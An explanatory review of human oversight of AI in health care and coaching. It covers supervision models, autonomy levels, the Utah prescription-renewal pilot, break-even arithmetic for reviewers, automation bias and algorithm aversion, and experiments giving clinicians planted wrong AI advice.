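# Human Oversight of AI in Health Care and Coaching: The Case For and Against a Supervising Professional

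## What it means to supervise an AI system in health

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read scans, suggest diagnoses, interview patients before appointments, coach people through changes in diet or exercise and, in the US state of Utah, renew prescriptions. Many of these systems have a supervising professional, who may be a physician, nurse, psychologist or other qualified person. This person can review, correct or stop the system's work and is accountable for the care given.

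Supervising professionals do very different things in practice. One radiologist may study every scan the software has marked, while a physician elsewhere may read a few dozen of last month's cases and never see the rest. People call both "human oversight", so the term needs a definition before anyone can ask whether oversight works.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when needed, for instance by correcting a result or halting the process. They can do this only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the job, train the people who do it and make it part of normal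 operations. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a physician's presence alone does not show that oversight is working.

One example from Gaube and colleagues is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. It highlights suspect areas and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan with those marks in view. That clinician both uses the tool and oversees it, since they can overrule it for that patient. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. Gaube and colleagues call checking single outputs real-time oversight and checking for patterns across many cases systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer for the people who enforce regulations and contracts. The argument over supervising professionals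 is mostly about the real-time layer, although some faults show up only across many cases.

### Types of system

Decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a prediction and leaves the decision to the clinician. For example, when a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, the software warns on screen that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The doctor can then pick another drug or dismiss the warning.

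*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways clinics build such software into their work. In a sequential workflow, the clinician reviews the case before seeing the software's output, while in a concurrent workflow the output is available from the start. The order matters for supervision because a clinician who sees the output first may never form an independent opinion to check it against.

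A conversational system talks directly with a patient or client in text or speech. For example, a man with raised blood sugar might tell a health coaching app each evening what he ate, and the app might suggest a walk after dinner and ask why he skipped yesterday's. Such apps appeal partly because clinical guidelines often call for far more lifestyle counselling than health systems have the staff to provide, as MedCity News (2026) reported. Other conversational systems do work that a doctor would normally do. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) asks a patient about symptoms in a text chat and can then offer possible diagnoses. Conversation is hard to supervise because advice arrives a sentence at a time and normally reaches the person immediately, so there may be no single document for a professional to approve.

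Traditional decision support often stops at a warning or a recommendation, according to *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, whereas software agents can start steps of their own, such as querying a health record or generating a report. These steps carry more risk when they affect a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order independently as different levels of agency.

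A repeat prescription is an everyday example. A patient in Utah who uses Doctronic's service confirms that she lives in the state, picks her medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's newsletter article *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. Doctronic's software also shows that the types overlap, because it questions the patient and then acts.

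### Forms of supervision

Under case-by-case review, a professional approves each output before it takes effect. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version of AMIE that works this way and tested it with actors playing patients. The system takes the history but may not give the patient an individual diagnosis or recommendation, and a separate program checks each reply for such advice. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

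Vedadi and colleagues call this arrangement asynchronous oversight because the physician need not be present for the interview. They took the idea from ordinary practice, where physicians already supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants and, in some settings, must co-sign the prescriptions and tests these colleagues propose.

When AMIE met real patients at a Boston clinic, the researchers chose live monitoring with the power to interrupt. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had a physician watch every chat over a video call with screen sharing, out of the patient's sight. The physician had instructions to break in on any of four grounds:

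- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress arising from the exchange with the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgment
- a request from the patient to stop.

Right after the chat, the same physician spoke with the patient, addressed their concerns and corrected any errors. This kind of monitoring requires a physician for every conversation, so it suits a first trial better than a busy service.

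Doctronic's pilot uses several forms of supervision in turn. Nonalgorithmic reports that, by design, the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a random sample of renewals, according to *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* by the Utah news outlet KSL. Reviewing a sample can reveal that a system is going wrong and give its operators reason to fix or stop it. But the review may come too late for a patient whose renewal was a mistake, and no physician sees her case if it falls outside the sample.

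Referral leaves routine cases to the system and sends the hard ones to a person. In the last stage of the Utah pilot, the software calls a clinician when its own rules require it. Jia and colleagues propose a related scheme in which set criteria determine whether the AI acts alone on a patient or only advises the clinician. Such schemes depend heavily on their criteria, and a system can refer a patient only on facts it has. A renewal service with no access to blood tests, for example, cannot identify a patient who needs referral because of a blood test result.

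Much of the literature sorts these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest method and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Bulk review can handle high volumes but catches harm to individuals late. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), adds a fourth category, "out of the loop", for AI that decides and acts with no human review.

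The phrase "human in the loop" also has several meanings. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it has roots in aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, and in autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are used to train the model further. A hospital that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

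Some researchers doubt that approving every output counts as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux, who treat the approver as part of the process because it produces nothing without their approval. In their account, an overseer must stand outside the process and be able to override it, so someone who merely approves cases routinely provides no oversight. This is a fair description of rubber-stamping, but it seems too strong as a general rule for medicine, where a physician who reads the transcript and rewrites the plan is both approving and correcting it.

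### Agent-only control

Under agent-only control, the AI system conducts the interaction and makes the decision, and no professional reviews the case before the result takes effect. Examples include a coaching app whose chats nobody reads and a prescription service whose physicians no longer review renewals before they go out. Later checks do not change the classification, because the prescription has already been sent.

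The difficult word in that definition is "reviews". Utah officials tried to pin it down in draft legislation of 24 November 2026, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

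- reviewing only a sample
- reviewing once the patient already has the output
- confirming merely that the software ran or that someone filled in the form
- letting the output proceed by default unless a clinician objects
- giving the clinician too heavy a load, or too little time or information, to judge the case in hand.

The exclusion for overloaded clinicians is the most demanding, because under it a service could have a physician sign every case and still, in substance, leave the AI in sole control. The exclusion for outputs that proceed by default would probably make the arrangement in the Boston study fail Utah's test. A physician watched every chat, but each of AMIE's messages reached the patient unless the physician intervened. Baum and Laux, by contrast, lean toward counting a physician who watches the chats as an overseer and have doubts about one who approves the AI's outputs.

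### Five levels of clinical autonomy

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a November 2026 viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu proposed a scale of five steps between an AI system giving advice and acting alone. An imaginary patient with high blood pressure illustrates the steps.

| Level | Name | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system charts the patient's home readings. |
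| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends a higher dose to the clinician. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the new prescription, and a clinician authorises it before it goes out. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system raises the dose by itself, within limits that clinicians fixed beforehand. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system runs the treatment over months and adapts its approach as the readings change. |

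At A2, unlike at A1, the software prepares something that the clinic's systems can execute, such as an order ready to send. A clinician must still give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before release.

This authorisation disappears between A2 and A3. Agent-only control begins at this line, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary because beyond it the system executes an action without anyone approving that action for that patient at that time. People still choose the task and set the limits, but in advance and for patients in general.

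A level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can be at several levels at once, and its level can change without any change to its code. On this reading, Doctronic's software was at A2 while a physician authorised each renewal, and it reaches A3 when renewals go out before a physician reviews them. The level does not depend on how capable the software is. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* notes that a highly capable system has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve what it does.

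Writers disagree about whether health care should move to higher levels of AI autonomy. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. PHTI, an institute that assesses health technology, uses its own four-level scale in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). It places most products on sale at the lower two levels and holds that the full value of AI requires progress towards the upper two. A scale cannot settle this disagreement because it shows who authorises an action, not whether the action is safe, which needs separate evidence.

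### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or miss something the system did not flag. For instance, a pharmacist who sees no warning on the screen might dispense a drug without reading the note about the patient's failing kidneys. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to stay alert to this bias.

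Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or override automated advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. For example, a dermatologist might see a program make one silly mistake about a mole and from then on trust her own judgment over the program's, although the program is right more often than she is. Each time she replaces the program's correct diagnosis with an incorrect one, she makes a wrong override. The same clinician can show both tendencies, deferring to one tool and dismissing another.

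Deskilling is the loss of a professional's skill through reliance on a system that does the task. A radiologist who has spent years looking first at the areas that software highlights may become worse at searching scans without it. The loss matters for supervision even when the software works, because he needs the same skill to notice what it missed.

### The dispute over the supervisor

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians want a physician in charge and hold that AI must keep to a "supportive role", as Advisory Board (2026) reports. Their position rests on an old assumption in medical computing that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone, which *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls the fundamental theorem of informatics. Critics raise two objections. The first is that the supervisor may be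 ineffective. Even Gaube and colleagues, who favour oversight, warn that poor design can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. The second is that a supervisor may make good AI worse, as the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. More time, better information and real authority might make an ineffective supervisor effective, but if the supervisor's corrections cause the errors, more authority to make them could do further damage.

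## When a supervisor should help in theory, and when not

A supervisor who changes an AI system's output may correct a mistake or introduce one. Which happens more often depends on the AI's error rate (e), the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects (d) and the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides (f). An error counts as corrected only if the supervisor notices it and replaces it with the right answer.

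### The break-even error rate

Without review, the share of cases that end in error is e. With review, the supervisor misses a share 1 − d of the AI's errors and adds new ones by overriding a share f of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps when this is less than e. In other words, the errors corrected, ed, must outnumber the errors added, (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the condition:

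e > f / (d + f)

Suppose a supervisor corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. With these illustrative figures, the supervisor breaks even when the AI's error rate is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 cases.

| AI error rate | Cases reviewed | AI errors | Errors corrected | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
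| 20% | All 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 10% | All 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | All 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |
| 10% | 200 flagged | 100 | 28 | 6.5 | 78.5 |

The supervisor is equally skilled in every row. When the AI's error rate is 20%, review removes a fifth of the errors. At 10%, review adds five errors per 1,000 outputs. At 2%, it triples the number of errors, because the supervisor can wrongly override any of 980 correct outputs and has only 20 errors to find. This supervisor would have to override fewer than one correct output in 120 for review to break even at 2%.

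The condition also shows when it can be wrong to assume, as people long have, that a human and a computer together do better than either alone. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. This is to be expected when the AI's error rate is below the break-even point.

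So far every error has counted the same, but errors in medicine rarely do equal harm. A missed AI error might do five times the harm of a wrong override, for example if the AI's errors are overlooked cancers and the wrong overrides are unnecessary repeat scans. The break-even point then becomes f / (5d + f), or about 2.4%. At a 10% error rate, review cuts total harm from 500 units to 345, although it still raises the number of errors from 100 to 105. If instead a wrong override does twice the harm of a missed error, the break-even point rises to 20%.

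The supervisor can also review only the cases that the software flags. In the table's last row, the software flags 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. The supervisor corrects 28 of the 70 and wrongly overrides six or seven of the 130 correct outputs, which leaves about 78 errors in all. Review helps here because the flagged cases have an error rate of 35%, well above break-even, while the other 800 have one below 4%. The benefit depends entirely on how well the software picks out likely errors. If it picked its 200 cases at random, review would leave 101 errors.

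Some evidence from radiology supports dividing cases this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and co-authors, who gave radiologists an AI system's probability for each diagnosis and told them these were well calibrated. Many radiologists still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. The combination of radiologist and AI did so poorly that Agarwal and co-authors recommended giving many cases either to a human alone or to the AI alone.

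### Why supervisors miss errors

The share of errors a supervisor corrects depends on working conditions as well as skill. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, gives several reasons to expect that share to fall as automation improves.

The best-known account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for trouble. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers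 without taking in what they are. Similarly, a professional required to sign every AI-drafted note could sign without taking in what it says.

A physician who approves 40 such notes a day from a system that makes a serious error once in 200 notes will receive about one serious error a week. Every other note she reads will strengthen her impression that the system is reliable. If the developer halves the error rate, she will receive one every two weeks and have even less reason to read closely.

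Bainbridge also pointed out that a plant installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task". That seems right when the supervisor has only the computer's data. It is less true of a physician who can gather her own evidence by pressing on the patient's abdomen or asking a question the software left out.

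Supervisors check automated systems less well when other work competes for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Staff in most clinics work under these conditions. Radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* strongly supported human oversight. Hospitals buy AI systems partly to relieve heavy workloads and time pressure, but the study warns that these pressures could make radiologists' reviews superficial, particularly when the system appears reliable.

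A fully attentive supervisor will still miss an error that she would have made herself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 family physicians in Madrid, who conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The physicians could see an AI assistant's suggestions in about half of the consultations. In the rest, the assistant ran unseen, and its leading suggestion was wrong in 47. The physicians made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of those 47 (40%) without having seen the suggestion. When they could see a wrong suggestion, they made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

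These results set a rough upper limit on how many AI errors review can correct. If physicians working alone make the same mistake as the AI in 40% of the cases it gets wrong, their independent judgment could correct at most 60% of its errors on cases like these, which the researchers chose because they were difficult. A study that counts every agreement with a wrong AI as automation bias will also overstate the bias, because some of those physicians would have made the same mistake without the AI.

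Some cases can be hard for both the AI and the physician. The AI model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. Without its advice, physicians chose the best treatment in only 47% of their decisions on such cases (106 of 225). Flagging the hardest cases for a physician may therefore catch many errors that she cannot correct. A physician's opinion can also influence the AI's advice, as Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, so an AI that has been given that opinion is a weaker check on it.

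The value of d also depends on who the reviewer is and how the AI's answer is presented. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. Physicians in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* followed wrong diagnoses far more often when the model listed several possibilities than when it gave its standard answer. A single value of d for "physicians" would miss most of this variation.

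### What aviation learned

Airlines faced these problems decades before hospitals did. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of clinicians and three co-authors in Lufthansa's flight safety department. It describes an "automation paradox" in which automation erodes pilots' skill and awareness, which creates a need for more automation. One senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger colleagues who followed the coloured line on their displays and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand.

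Their example of a supervisor who failed is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle to control speed and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly. Nobody was watching the speed, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. The pilots had the authority and every reason to intervene, but they did not know that anything was wrong.

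Bainbridge argued that taking over is hard partly because skills fade without use, so a once experienced operator who has only watched for years may be out of practice when the alarm sounds. The situation is also likely to be unusual, so it takes more skill than normal work. In the plants she described, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A physician who opens the transcript of an AI interview has no such preparation, since she took no part in the conversation. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

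Aviation made that investment. According to Ong and colleagues, the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and airlines encourage them to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand it again.

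Medicine has few equivalents. Ong and colleagues mention the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images, but most physicians face no such test after their specialty exams. They propose that clinicians handle a minimum number of cases without AI, which would preserve their skills and provide a baseline for measuring any loss. They also suggest simulations in which the AI fails and unannounced periods without AI during ordinary work. Bainbridge had warned against the cruder approach of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Simulated failures avoid some of that risk because operators learn afterwards that the failure was an exercise.

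The comparison has limits, some of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients vary far more than aircraft of the same model, and they make their own choices. Aviation also has well-funded central bodies to enforce its rules. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system beyond its certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind. A language model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, and it is still an open question whether engineers can build comparable limits into it.

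Physicians also get less feedback than pilots. A pilot who lets the speed drop will soon find out, but physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Even prompt feedback may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those barely sensitive to it. The physicians treated a series of these patients and could have learned from the results that the two groups responded equally, but they struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. Experience with a faulty system may therefore improve supervision less than one would hope.

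### How distrust adds errors

Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect from complacency. It raises f, the share of correct outputs that the supervisor overrides. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have seen the algorithm outperform the human. A supervisor may be especially prone to this because her job is to look for the AI's mistakes, so she sees more of them than most users do.

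Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They noted that other writers had cited the 2015 paper, which concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, as if it covered the use of algorithms in general. A review of this literature in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* concludes that resistance to AI advice is "neither universal nor stable" and reports that giving people even slight control over an imperfect algorithm can reduce this resistance. But Logg and colleagues also found that professional forecasters valued algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Expertise and seeing an algorithm err both go with aversion, and supervising professionals are experts who regularly see the system fail.

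In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 10% of the time. The advice raised average accuracy by just one percentage point, and dermatologists with more experience relied on it less. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the oesophagus for early cancer, reports that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Some even changed a right answer to a wrong one while the AI was showing the right one.

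Distrust can grow even when the AI makes no mistakes. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound, and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves expert accepted less and less of the advice over the series, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly weighing it against their own judgment. The decline was smaller when the system stayed silent on some decisions, even though the researchers chose those decisions at random. Among people who did not consider themselves expert, however, these silences tended to lower acceptance. If the result carries over to medicine, asking specialists to look at fewer AI outputs might lower f as well as save them time.

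Telling supervisors to be more sceptical in general is a poor remedy for missed errors, because they will reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. Suppose a training course raises the share of errors corrected from 40% to 50% but doubles wrong overrides from 5% to 10%. The break-even point rises from 11% to 17%, and at a 20% AI error rate the supervisor now leaves 180 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 160. Training improves accuracy only if it helps the supervisor tell right outputs from wrong ones well enough that the extra corrections outnumber the extra wrong overrides. The dermatologists relied on correct advice only very slightly more than on incorrect advice.

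### The charge that review is symbolic

*Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, argues that human review works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection.

A purely symbolic supervisor has a d close to zero. Her f is probably close to zero too, because someone who approves nearly everything rarely overrides a correct output. Suppose the AI errs in 10% of cases, and she corrects 10% of its errors and wrongly overrides 0.5% of its correct outputs. Her review then cuts errors from 100 to about 95 per 1,000 cases. That is a small benefit for so much signing, and the review may give the hospital false confidence.

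Abulibdeh and colleagues give three reasons why review fails. The best supported, which is consistent with research on attention and workload, is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the software's output. Incentives can also discourage them from overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means extra documentation, a patient to reassure and, if the tool turns out to be right, liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis, so a busy clinician could easily order a biopsy she thinks is unnecessary.

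Still, an organisation can change many of these constraints. According to Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, human judgment protects patients when clinicians know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. Where a hospital can pay for those conditions, the constraints are a reason to improve review. They are a much stronger argument against relying on a supervising clinician in the low-income and middle-income countries that Abulibdeh and colleagues discuss, where clinicians have very large patient loads. Abulibdeh and colleagues think that oversight which assumes a clinician is always available is unrealistic there and may create risk.

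Another of their reasons is that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. Software that underestimates pain in one group of patients, for instance, would repeat the mistake in every hospital that uses it. By itself, this is a reason to worry about the AI's error rate, and review can help most when that rate is high. It counts against review only if supervisors are bad at catching these particular errors. They may well be, because software can learn its bias from clinicians' past decisions, and the clinicians who check it may share that bias.

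The remaining reason concerns intersectional harms, which fall on people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer fails to catch these harms. Their argument is persuasive about what one person can see. A physician who treats two elderly migrant women a month will not discover that the software misses heart attacks in such patients twice as often as in others. The argument therefore supports adding systemic oversight across many cases, but it does not show that checking single cases is useless.

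Their proposed remedies go beyond the individual clinician. They want clinical teams to treat AI as one voice in their deliberations, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability.

In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) review research from 2018 to 2025 and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI with human oversight produces better results than either automated AI or clinicians alone. However, their narrative review pools no data and leaves out studies that dealt only with fully automated AI, so it cannot establish how often supervision helps, or by how much.

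A hospital also can't tell whether a supervisor's review is effective by timing it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* points out that a long review may still be rubber-stamping, while a quick one may be effective. A more direct test is to give supervisors a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, without saying which is which, and count how many of each they change.

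### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula requires an error rate that few clinics know. A developer may have measured the rate on patients unlike the clinic's own, and the clinic may not learn the right answer for months, if ever. The formula also treats each output as either right or wrong, but a supervisor may improve an adequate treatment plan, order another test or phone the patient before deciding.

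Review takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. At three minutes a case, checking 1,000 cases takes 50 hours and checking 200 takes ten. A small reduction in errors may not justify 50 hours of review if patients elsewhere are waiting to be seen. But correcting one error can be worth more than the formula allows, because a supervisor who reports it may lead the developer to fix a fault that would have harmed many others.

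Patients may also want a clinician involved for reasons other than reducing errors. Ong and colleagues cite a large multinational survey in which patients consistently preferred clinicians to lead when AI helped with a diagnosis, and were reluctant to see AI replace them. Some people favour supervision because it leaves a person responsible for the outcome.

Finally, all three quantities change over time. Developers update their models, and each update can change the error rate and the kinds of error that remain, while supervisors change more slowly. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Ong and colleagues similarly worry that young doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skills that their seniors risk losing. Future supervisors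 may therefore perform less well than today's.

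## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Case-by-case review relies on people to check AI output effectively and consistently, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that they do not always do so. Researchers can measure how well clinicians check by planting errors in an AI system's output and counting how many end up in the clinicians' decisions. The researchers know the right answer to every case because they choose the errors.

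### Early experiments

Research on automation bias predates chatbots, and in 2012 Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of how often the bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. Some of the older evidence concerns quite simple software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

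In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published a much starker result from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes their experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

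| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read a mammogram without a suggestion. Some would have graded the 12 difficult cases wrongly on their own, so automation bias cannot account for the whole drop. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI marks, though with only nine readers, who looked at 20 brain scans. Some of the marks pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks and in seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

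Experience therefore seems to protect supervisors from wrong advice, but it is unclear how much. Even the most senior radiologists in the mammography experiment misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases.

### Biased predictions and heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Its nine vignettes described patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood, and gave each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

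The clinicians judged the first two patients without AI, and 73.0% of those judgments were correct. For the next six, they saw an AI model's estimate of how likely each diagnosis was. The model was reasonably accurate for three of these patients, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and another overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

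Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. US regulators had asked for such explanations, hoping clinicians would use them to spot faulty reasoning.

| Predictions | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

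The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). Clinicians made three judgments per patient, so this is about one extra wrong judgment for every three patients. Live Science reports that clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time without AI and 55.1% with the biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians' main mistake was diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

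The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Yet the researchers had made the faults easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which a model meant to detect pneumonia had picked out signs of age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, says in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heatmap for heart failure highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such faults and stop relying on the predictions.

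A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but the clinician still has to work out that highlighted bones mean the model is responding to the patient's age. Many participants may not have known to look for this. Two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. None were radiologists, who might have read the heatmaps better, but hospital clinicians like those in the study make the treatment decisions.

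*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

### A false diagnosis for trained physicians

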